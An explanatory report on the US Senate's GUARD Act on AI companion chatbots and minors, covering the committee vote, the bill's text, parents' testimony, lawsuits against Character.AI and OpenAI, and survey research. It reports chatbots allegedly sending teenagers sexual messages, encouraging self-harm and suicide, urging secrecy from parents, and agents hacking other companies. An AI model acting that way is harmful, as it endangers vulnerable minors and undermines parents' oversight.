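# The GUARD Act: the US Senate bill on AI chatbots and minors

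## The committee vote of April 30, 2026, and the bill it approved

On Thursday, April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to approve the GUARD Act (S. 3062), short for the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act. The bill would bar anyone under 18 from artificial intelligence chatbots that act as companions and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also fine companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that involve minors in sexual content or push them toward suicide or violence. The bill will become law only if the full Senate and the House of Representatives pass it in identical form and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

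The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) records every senator's vote. The 12 Republicans were Grassley (the chairman), Graham, Cornyn, Lee, Cruz, Hawley, Tillis, Kennedy, Blackburn, Schmitt, Britt and Moody. The 10 Democrats were Durbin, Whitehouse, Klobuchar, Coons, Blumenthal, Hirono, Booker, Padilla, Welch and Schiff. Six of the 22 (Tillis, Schmitt, Coons, Hirono, Padilla and Welch) voted by proxy, meaning a colleague cast the absent senator's vote. No other roll call at the meeting was unanimous. The committee split 12 to 10 along party lines on three nominees and 18 to 4 on a carjacking bill.

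Much of the coverage of the Thursday vote appeared a day later, on May 1, including eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026). Some accounts give the wrong day. Medill News Service, which Northwestern University's journalism school runs, placed the vote on Wednesday, and a later version of its story dated the meeting to April 29. S. 2544, a different Senate bill with the same short name, was on the same committee's agenda in February 2026.

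### Chatbots and companion chatbots

An AI chatbot is a program that a person can write or speak to in ordinary language and that composes its replies during the conversation. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A telephone menu with a fixed set of recorded answers is not a chatbot, because its developer wrote every answer in advance. Similarly, the bill that the committee approved covers software that accepts open-ended input and whose responses are "not fully predetermined." It excludes tools that give only limited replies and cannot respond outside a narrow purpose.

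A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, often across many conversations. The example that came up at the meeting was Character.AI, a service where users talk with chatbots that play characters. The bill uses the term "AI companion", which it defines as a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user" in one of the ways the bill lists.

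The bill names no products and defines AI companions by how a chatbot behaves toward its user, not by its brand or main purpose. Medill News Service reported that the bill separates companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, which is roughly right, but a general-purpose chatbot could also count as a companion, depending on its behavior. The classification matters because some of the bill's duties apply to every AI chatbot and others only to AI companions.

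### From introduction to markup

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the bill on October 28, 2025. Four senators cosponsored it from the start: Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy, both Democrats from Connecticut; Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia; and Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, on which Hawley, Blumenthal and Britt sit.

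The sponsors give slightly different accounts of how the bill began. Blumenthal described it as the result of work on AI that he and Hawley began in 2023, and of a hearing at which parents testified about their children (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*). Hawley credited Britt, telling the committee that the bill started when she asked him, after a hearing on the subject, why Congress could never do anything to protect children (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

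On December 10, 2025, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley announced seven more cosponsors in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025): the Republicans Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee, and the Democrats Mark Kelly, Ruben Gallego, Maggie Hassan and Peter Welch. Eight others joined later, the last of them Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat whom the committee added on the day of the vote. The version of the bill that the committee sent back to the Senate, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), lists 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans. Including Hawley, 20 senators, a fifth of the chamber, sponsored the bill. Nine of them sit on the Judiciary Committee, so 13 of the 22 votes for the bill came from senators who had not sponsored it.

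The bill was on the committee's agenda for April 23 (congressdocket, *Business meeting to consider S.1572*), a week before the vote. The committee commonly holds a bill over the first time it appears on an agenda, as Grassley explained about four other bills in February (*Grassley Opens Judiciary Committee Executive Business Meeting to Consider U.S. Attorneys*, 2026).

The meeting of April 30 was a markup, the session at which a committee debates a bill, amends it and decides whether to send it to the full Senate. The first amendment is often a substitute (formally, an "amendment in the nature of a substitute"). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate*, a substitute replaces a bill's entire text and can include changes that individual members proposed before the meeting. Hawley offered one for the GUARD Act, and the committee adopted it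 by unanimous consent, with no objection and no request for a recorded vote. The committee then approved the amended bill in a 22-0 roll-call vote.

After a markup, the committee reports the bill to the full Senate, and the bill goes on the Senate's Calendar of Business, a numbered list of measures eligible for debate and a vote on the Senate floor. The GUARD Act joined the calendar on May 11 as number 406. Being on the calendar doesn't give a bill a date for floor action. In practice the majority leader chooses what the Senate takes up, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor*. Even a bill with unanimous support in committee can wait indefinitely.

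Committee members acknowledged as they voted that passing the bill would be difficult, Whitford (2026) reported in *US Senate AI bill would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use*. Two other children's online safety bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and an update of the children's privacy law known as COPPA 2.0, won Senate approval in recent years but stalled in the House, as Duball notes in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The GUARD Act does have a House version, which Representatives Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced on the day of the markup.

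### What the senators said

Several parents of harmed children were in the room, and most of the speeches were about why Congress should act at all. Britt argued that if companies can build machines that solve some of the world's hardest problems, they can also stop those machines from encouraging self-harm, and should have done so without a law. She asked the leaders of both parties to bring the bill to the floor quickly. Coons compared AI with social media, which Congress had been slow to regulate. He said AI is more powerful and is developing faster, so "we have even less time to do an effective job at reining it in".

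Blumenthal similarly argued that Congress had been wrong to rely on social media companies to regulate themselves. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he told the committee. He also warned his colleagues that the bill was "not across the finish line." He predicted that technology companies would work against it behind the scenes, whatever they said in public, and would invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

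Hawley called the bill "a common sense, targeted, tailored effort". Duball reports that he also described its approach as "very modest" and said the sponsors "could've gone a lot broader". Hawley stressed that the bill does not ban chatbots altogether and that companies could still offer age-appropriate ones for learning and leisure.

Two senators who voted for the bill had reservations about its terms. Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, raised "potential privacy and security risks with the age verification component" and suggested that the committee could still fine-tune that part. Immediately after the vote, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, spoke about beneficial uses of chatbots and cited the Alpha School in Texas, which teaches children with AI. Medill News Service presented his remarks as a call to revise the bill's total ban on chatbots for children, but the bill bans only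 companions for them. Cruz's point would still matter for an educational chatbot that behaves like a companion. The 22-0 vote is good evidence that the committee wanted the bill to move forward, but weaker evidence that all 22 senators were content with the wording.

### The five parts of the bill

The approved bill would work as follows:

- Age verification: a company that offers an AI companion must establish that each user is an adult, by something stronger than the user's own word or a typed birth date.
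- The companion ban: if the check finds that a user is a minor, the company must keep that user away from its AI companions.
- Disclosures: every AI chatbot open to the public must tell users that it is not a human being and not a licensed professional.
- Criminal offenses: a company faces fines of up to $250,000 per offense if it offers a chatbot knowing, or consciously ignoring a serious risk, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, self-injury or violence.
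- Enforcement: the US Attorney General may seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the first three parts, and state attorneys general may ask courts to order a company to stop.

All of this would take effect 180 days after the bill became law.

### Two texts under one name

The GUARD Act now has two versions because the committee replaced everything in the bill. The introduced text is the bill as Hawley filed it on October 28, 2025. The committee text is the replacement the committee approved on April 30, 2026. The reported bill contains both, with the introduced text struck through and the committee text after it in italics.

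The committee text is still a proposal. Carr (2007), writing for the Congressional Research Service, explained that a committee's amendments are recommendations that become part of a bill only if the full Senate approves them. But the committee text is the version the 22 senators voted for and are asking the Senate to pass. Grassley reported the bill without a written report, according to the list of actions on wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* page. The senators therefore left no official explanation of why they changed the wording, and readers have to compare the two texts to see what changed.

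The two versions of the bill apply the age check to different products. The introduced text required a company to have "each individual accessing an artificial intelligence chatbot" make an account, and to verify the age of every account holder. In the committee text, the account requirement applies to "each individual accessing an AI companion".

If a 40-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot to fix spreadsheet formulas, the introduced text would have required the company to freeze that person's account on the day the law took effect and restore it only after verifying the user's age. The committee text would require this only if the chatbot met the definition of an AI companion. Neither text bans minors from all chatbots. Under the introduced text, a 15-year-old who uses an ordinary homework chatbot would also have had to go through an age check, but could then have kept using it while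 being barred from AI companions. Under the committee text, the student would face a check only if the homework chatbot counted as an AI companion.

Press accounts of the bill conflict largely because some describe the first version and others the second. Before the markup, Legis1 (2026), a political news service, wrote that companies operating AI chatbots would have to verify their users' ages. That was accurate for the introduced text, the only version the committee had at the time. After the vote, Medill News Service wrote that the bill would "require all chatbots verify a user's age", which was out of date because the committee had adopted the substitute. Its story also quoted Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who said that everyone using an AI chatbot would have to pass some form of age verification, which fits the introduced text. Under the committee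 text, her concern about anonymity applies to adults who use companions, a smaller group, though how much smaller depends on how many chatbots fit the definition of a companion.

The bill's official title still describes a bill "to require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures", although the committee text would no longer do that. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which Hawley offered at the markup, strikes everything "after the enacting clause", the formal opening line of a bill. The official title stands above that line, so it did not change. The short title in section 1 is a better guide, since the introduced text is called the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025 and the committee text is called the Act of 2026.

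## The families' testimony and lawsuits behind the bill

Three parents told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that chatbots had sexually exploited their children or encouraged them to harm themselves. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later. All three parents had already sued the companies involved, and many more families have sued since. The suits have made public many messages that chatbots wrote to teenagers. As of early December 2026, no court has found in any of the cases described here that a chatbot caused a death.

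### The hearing of September 16, 2025

The Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs, heard five witnesses under oath. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists three Republican and four Democratic senators as present. Hawley said he had invited the technology companies and personally asked Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone. None of them came, so nobody at the hearing challenged the parents' accounts or gave the companies' side.

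The first witness was a mother from East Texas whom the transcript calls Jane Doe. Her teenage son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable from age 12. Doe said that within months he went from being happy and social to having daily panic attacks, paranoia and thoughts of harming himself and others. She later found the conversations on his phone. She testified that chatbots had sent him sexual messages, encouraged him to injure himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She said he had never harmed himself before, and that his first injuries dated from the time a chatbot raised the idea. By the time of the hearing he had spent six months in residential care.

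Hawley pointed out that Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and that her son had no social media accounts. He thought this answered the companies' usual argument that parents should supervise their children better.

Doe also said that when she sued, Character.AI forced the case into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100. Several senators called the $100 an offer of compensation, and Doe agreed when Hawley put it that way, but in her opening statement she had described it only as a cap on liability.

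Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. She said Character.AI chatbots had engaged him in sexual role play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him it was not human or that he should talk to a person. On the last night of his life, it urged him to "come home" to it. Garcia had still not seen his final messages because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

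Matthew Raine, from Orange County, California, lost his 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025. Adam used ChatGPT, which the family thought of as a study tool. Raine said it "gradually turned itself into a confidant and then a suicide coach." Adam once wrote to it that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning, so that someone would stop him. ChatGPT told him not to let them find it. Raine told Hawley that he believes Adam would be alive if the chatbot had answered that message differently.

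The other two witnesses were specialists. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, presented polling and product tests and named Meta and Character.AI as the worst companies. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association argued that chatbots agree with their users about almost everything, while teenagers learn empathy and compromise from the friction in real friendships. He also said the long-term effects of AI need much more research.

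Durbin asked the parents what they had noticed first. Doe and Garcia said their sons had stayed in their rooms. Garcia's son also lost interest in hiking and fishing and began to do worse at school. Raine recalled that Adam had avoided him for the last 30 to 45 days of his life. Prinstein said that some of these changes are signs of depression. The changes could therefore mean that a chatbot made a healthy teenager ill, or that a teenager who was already becoming ill turned to a chatbot, which then made things worse.

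### What the witnesses asked Congress to do

Britt asked each witness what one thing they most wanted from the companies or Congress. Torney answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors," which nearly summarizes the bill. Prinstein asked for frequent reminders that AI is not human and a rule against chatbots calling themselves therapists. Both versions of the GUARD Act adopted these ideas.

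Garcia wanted a broader ban than either version of the bill would impose. She said that chatbots in their current form are not safe for children, and that age verification should keep everyone under 18 away from them.

Raine called parental controls the bare minimum and doubted they would solve the problem, because he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to Adam. He wanted chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide and self-harm with minors. He argued that this was technically possible because ChatGPT already shut down conversations on some politically sensitive topics. The committee text is narrower than his request because its self-harm offense covers chatbots that induce minors to hurt themselves, not every conversation about the subject.

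Doe asked for safety testing and independent certification before companies release AI products to children, and for families to be able to go to court instead of arbitration. The committee text includes neither. Senator Durbin described a separate bill, his AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm their systems cause. Senator Hawley said he had introduced legislation to let victims and their parents sue, and called it "the reform we ought to start with." The GUARD Act, which he introduced the following month, relies instead on age checks, bans and government enforcement.

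### The family statements of April 2026

When the committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* quoted statements by Garcia, Matthew and Maria Raine, and a mother named Mandi Furniss. Fox News wrote that the families testified at the meeting that day, but committees don't hear witnesses at markups like this one. Senator Josh Hawley's office said only that parents watched the vote, in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

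The statements added little to the September testimony. Garcia again said chatbots had groomed her son, and the Raines again used the phrase "suicide coach." Furniss said her teenager became paranoid and homicidal after using chatbots that engaged in sexual role play and turned him against his family. Her account closely matches Jane Doe's, including the remark about killing his parents over screen time and the residential treatment that followed, so the two may describe the same case.

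### The legal claims

The families' lawsuits apply ordinary injury law to a new kind of product. A defective-design claim alleges that a product is dangerous because of how the company designed it. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful. To win a negligence claim, a family must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Relatives can recover damages for wrongful death only if they prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the death.

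In a chatbot case, the alleged defect is usually the chatbot's behavior. Garcia, for example, told the senators that Character.AI designed its chatbots to seem human, to mirror and validate children's emotions, and to keep children online. She said the company could have included safeguards and crisis protocols but chose not to.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. The suit also named Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. Both founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Mealey's described the case as a product liability and negligence suit in *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence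 Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026), while Garcia called it a wrongful-death suit.

The complaint alleged that Sewell had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, according to a wire report in Dawn. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages, but the judge did not accept that argument at that early stage of the case. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

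The case never went to trial. On January 7, 2026, the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle "in principle," and the court dismissed the suit. They had 90 days to finalize the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April, and press coverage of the company in October still described the case as settled. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News. The parties did not disclose the terms.

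Companies settle lawsuits for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. These settlements suggest that the defendants saw some risk in going to trial, but they don't establish that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

### The case of Juliana Peralta

On the day of the Senate hearing, another family sued Character.AI over the death of a 13-year-old Colorado girl. Torney named her in his testimony as Juliana Peralta, and Klobuchar also raised her case. McQue (2026) tells the story of Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, and reports that Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

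Juliana died in 2023, before Sewell Setzer, but her parents did not learn about her chatbot conversations until 2025. Klobuchar said that Juliana had discussed suicide with a Character.AI chatbot. The wrongful-death suit alleges that the AI contributed to her suicide, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The two-year gap suggests that other families may not know what their children discussed with chatbots. The delay also makes it harder to reconstruct what else was happening in a child's life at the time.

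The January 2026 settlements covered litigation in Colorado, so they very probably ended this suit too, less than four months after it began. The court therefore had little time to test the family's evidence or the company's defenses.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and plans to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KOA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, points to the company's trouble earning revenue and the lawsuits over minors' deaths. On October 14, Oregon and a bipartisan group of other states filed a notice in the bankruptcy case that raised concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices and called for protections for children (Nguyen (2026), *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action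 to Protect Kids and Consumers*). Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, so families with new claims would probably have to pursue them in bankruptcy court.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California state court in August 2025. Their complaint says Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Matthew Raine told the senators that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch it ahead of competitors.

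The suit's main theory is strict product liability. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, the suit alleges that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines also allege failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT," Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it.

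The Raines and OpenAI agree that ChatGPT referred Adam to help. Klobuchar noted at the hearing that Matthew Raine's written testimony mentions several referrals to a suicide hotline. Raine objects that the conversation continued when Adam ignored them. OpenAI cites the referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked, while the family sees them as evidence that the system detected the danger and failed to act on it.

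Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in about six months, six times as often as Adam did. A message that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so that total may include some of the referrals OpenAI cites in its defense. Neither side's count shows how the chatbot responded at the moments that mattered most, so a court would have to read the conversations.

#### From one lawsuit to 33

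In February 2026, the California Superior Court (2026) ordered the Raine case and other suits against OpenAI to be coordinated before a single judge in San Francisco. Matthew Raine had opposed the move. The order covered 12 cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

Most of the early cases were about adults. The request for coordination discussed eight suits, and only two involved minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. Five of the eight were wrongful-death cases, over the deaths of Raine, Lacey and three adults aged 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). The GUARD Act's companion ban protects only minors, so it would not have applied to those three adults.

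By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, announced the suit and two others on October 16.

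Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith. The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas without being asked. It also alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death, and that it neither stopped the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked about ending his life. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

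In the Raine and Habib cases, both families describe a general-purpose chatbot that started as a homework tool and became something more personal. The bill's companion ban would have applied to either boy only if ChatGPT's behavior toward him met the bill's definition of an AI companion.

Before the San Francisco court considers what caused any of these deaths, it faces a dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families reply that the harm came from design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. At the hearing, Blumenthal took the families' side, comparing AI to a toaster or a car "except it's intangible." If OpenAI wins this argument, the families could still pursue negligence claims, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

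### What a court would have to decide about causation

The text of the chats is the families' strongest evidence. The parents found many of the messages on their children's devices, and Hawley displayed some of them on posters at the hearing. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI relies on the same chat history as the family. Courts may still have to decide which messages are authentic or taken out of context, but the main dispute is over how the messages affected the children.

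To win, a family generally has to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, but not that it was the only cause. Evidence that a teenager was already suicidal would therefore not automatically defeat the claim. A company might even have had more reason to be careful if the user's messages to its chatbot showed that they were at risk. But the family would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot made a real difference, which is hard because suicide usually has several causes that outsiders cannot easily separate.

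The cases differ in how well they could answer that question. Doe's evidence about timing is useful because she says her son had no history of self-harm and his first injuries coincided with a particular conversation. The Raines' case relies more on what ChatGPT told their son, who, by OpenAI's account, had been having suicidal thoughts for years. Neither account shows how the teenager would have fared without the chatbot.

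Politicians have often written as if the chatbots' role were settled. Hawley's office said on the day of the vote that children had died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots." The families allege this, and the messages they have published make it plausible, but no court has found it to be true. Congress can still legislate to reduce a risk without proof that it caused a particular death.

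### Meta's chatbot rules and Hawley's inquiry

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Hawley read from it at the hearing. It allowed chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness. Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic talk with children after the news agency asked about them.

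Blackburn said that she and Blumenthal had written to Meta in April 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with minors. She read out a response from an unnamed Meta spokesman, who had called the use described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." The leaked rules weakened that defense because they showed that Meta had considered romantic conversations with children and had approved them in writing.

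The document shows what Meta permitted, but not how often such conversations took place or whether they hurt anyone. It also doesn't cover the products in the families' lawsuits. Hawley asked Garcia and Doe whether the same thing had happened to their sons, acknowledging that theirs was "a different company" but adding that "it's the same policy." Garcia said that was correct, but her answer is evidence of how Character.AI's chatbots behaved, not of what the company's written rules allowed.

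Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into Meta after the Reuters report and widened it two days after the hearing. His office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that he had asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap for all their communications about their chatbot policies. These records could show what the companies knew about the risks to minors, which matters because the bill's criminal offenses depend on a company's state of mind.

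### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State governments began suing OpenAI after the committee's vote. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts on October 14. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the technology newsletter Platformer, notes that seven of the eight (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) have Republican attorneys general, and the other is Arizona. It adds that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

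The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. Some of the claims have little to do with children. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies, and Idaho warns in its complaint of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse," according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states are asking for financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)).

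The states are suing under their consumer protection laws, and their central claim is that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was and how well the company had tested it. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that a company's statements were misleading, not that its product caused a particular person's death. The states could therefore win without any court deciding whether ChatGPT caused the deaths in the families' lawsuits.

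OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with parental controls and stronger protections around topics such as suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that product. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version.

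State lawsuits can win concessions from companies without a final judgment. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims from nearly every state. The company also promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Those measures bind only Meta, whereas the GUARD Act would apply to every company that offers the chatbots it covers.

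## What research shows about minors and companion chatbots

Millions of young Americans ask chatbots for emotional support, and researchers posing as minors have repeatedly gotten sexual or dangerous replies. Far fewer studies have followed real teenagers to see how such conversations affect them. The GUARD Act's sponsors justify the bill in its findings section by stating that AI companions exploit minors' developmental vulnerabilities and expose them to grooming, addiction and self-harm. The evidence is strongest on exposure to sexual and self-harm content and weakest on addiction.

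### How many minors use chatbots for companionship

Estimates of teenagers' use range from about one in eight to almost three in four. The highest is from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey for Common Sense Media, whose representative testified at the September 2025 hearing. Three other surveys covered emotional uses of chatbots or AI in general: the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026); *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), led by the research organization RAND; and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).

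| Survey | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever using an AI companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Using one for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever using a chatbot to "get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
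| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever using AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | About 32% (37% of AI users) |

The 72% figure depends on a broad definition of AI companions. Robb and Mann told teenagers that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters" and named Character.AI and Replika as examples, but they also counted general tools such as ChatGPT when used as companions. A teenager who had once chatted with ChatGPT about a bad day could therefore answer yes. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was probably still large.

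In the same survey, 52% of the teenagers used companions at least a few times a month, and 33% used them for some social purpose, such as practicing conversation or role-play. Only 9% treated one as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious conversation. The survey did not use the bill's definition, so these figures don't measure how many minors the committee text would affect.

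The other surveys' results differ for similar reasons. A teenager who complains to a chatbot about a friend may not think of that as "emotional support" but would probably agree that it was discussing a personal problem. The RAND figure also includes young adults, who use chatbots this way more often (24% of those aged 18 to 21). The rate for those under 18 is about 16%, calculated from the published numbers.

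That rate seems to have risen quickly. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for this kind of advice as of early 2025. Its figures imply about 8% for minors, half the rate in November. The questions changed slightly between the two surveys and the samples were small, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

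Surveys also depend on what teenagers remember and are willing to admit. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, instead analyzed what 3,363 minors typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025. The children's parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app whose maker employs some of the researchers. The team counted each child's use of one app on one day as a unit, and sorted 42,355 of these "app-days" by topic. A single app-day could cover several topics:

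- 62% included using the chatbot as a tool, for example for homework.
- 15% included sexual role-play, and 8% romantic role-play.
- 15% included violence, often within role-play.
- 6% included friendly conversation.
- 3% included asking for support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness.

Sexual role-play was far more common than asking for comfort, although emotional support has received more attention in surveys and Senate testimony. Sixteen percent of the children engaged in sexual role-play at least once. Companion apps had the highest rates, but more than 100 children also used ChatGPT for romantic role-play, and more than 450 talked to it as a friend.

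### Developmental vulnerability

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on adolescence that gives good reason to expect minors to be more susceptible than adults. In the teenage years, the parts of the brain that support self-control are still maturing, emotional reactions are strong, and peer relationships matter a great deal. Mental disorders also begin most often at around 14 or 15. A chatbot is always available and tends to agree with its user, partly because developers train it on people's ratings of its answers, and people often prefer flattering ones. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal to adolescents, especially those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable.

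Robb and Mann found that 27% of teenagers aged 13 and 14 trusted an AI companion's advice "quite a bit" or "completely", compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) cites a survey of 3,466 US teenagers by Hinduja and Patchin, in which 13-year-olds reported more harm from chatbots than older teenagers did.

The keystroke data show the same pattern. Among children under 12, sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of app-days, depending on age. At 16 and 17, the rates for sexual and romantic role-play were between 2% and 8%. Maheux and colleagues caution that parents may have entered some ages wrongly, that siblings may share devices, and that parents may be more likely to monitor a young child who already takes risks.

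These findings support the claim that minors are more vulnerable, but "exploit" also suggests that companies take advantage of that vulnerability. Agreeable chatbots flatter adults too, so the design alone doesn't prove that a company was targeting children. Companies' internal records would be better evidence of targeting than studies of users.

### Grooming and sexual content

Grooming normally means that an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. A chatbot's messages can follow the same pattern of flattery, secrecy and increasingly sexual talk, even though the chatbot has no such plan.

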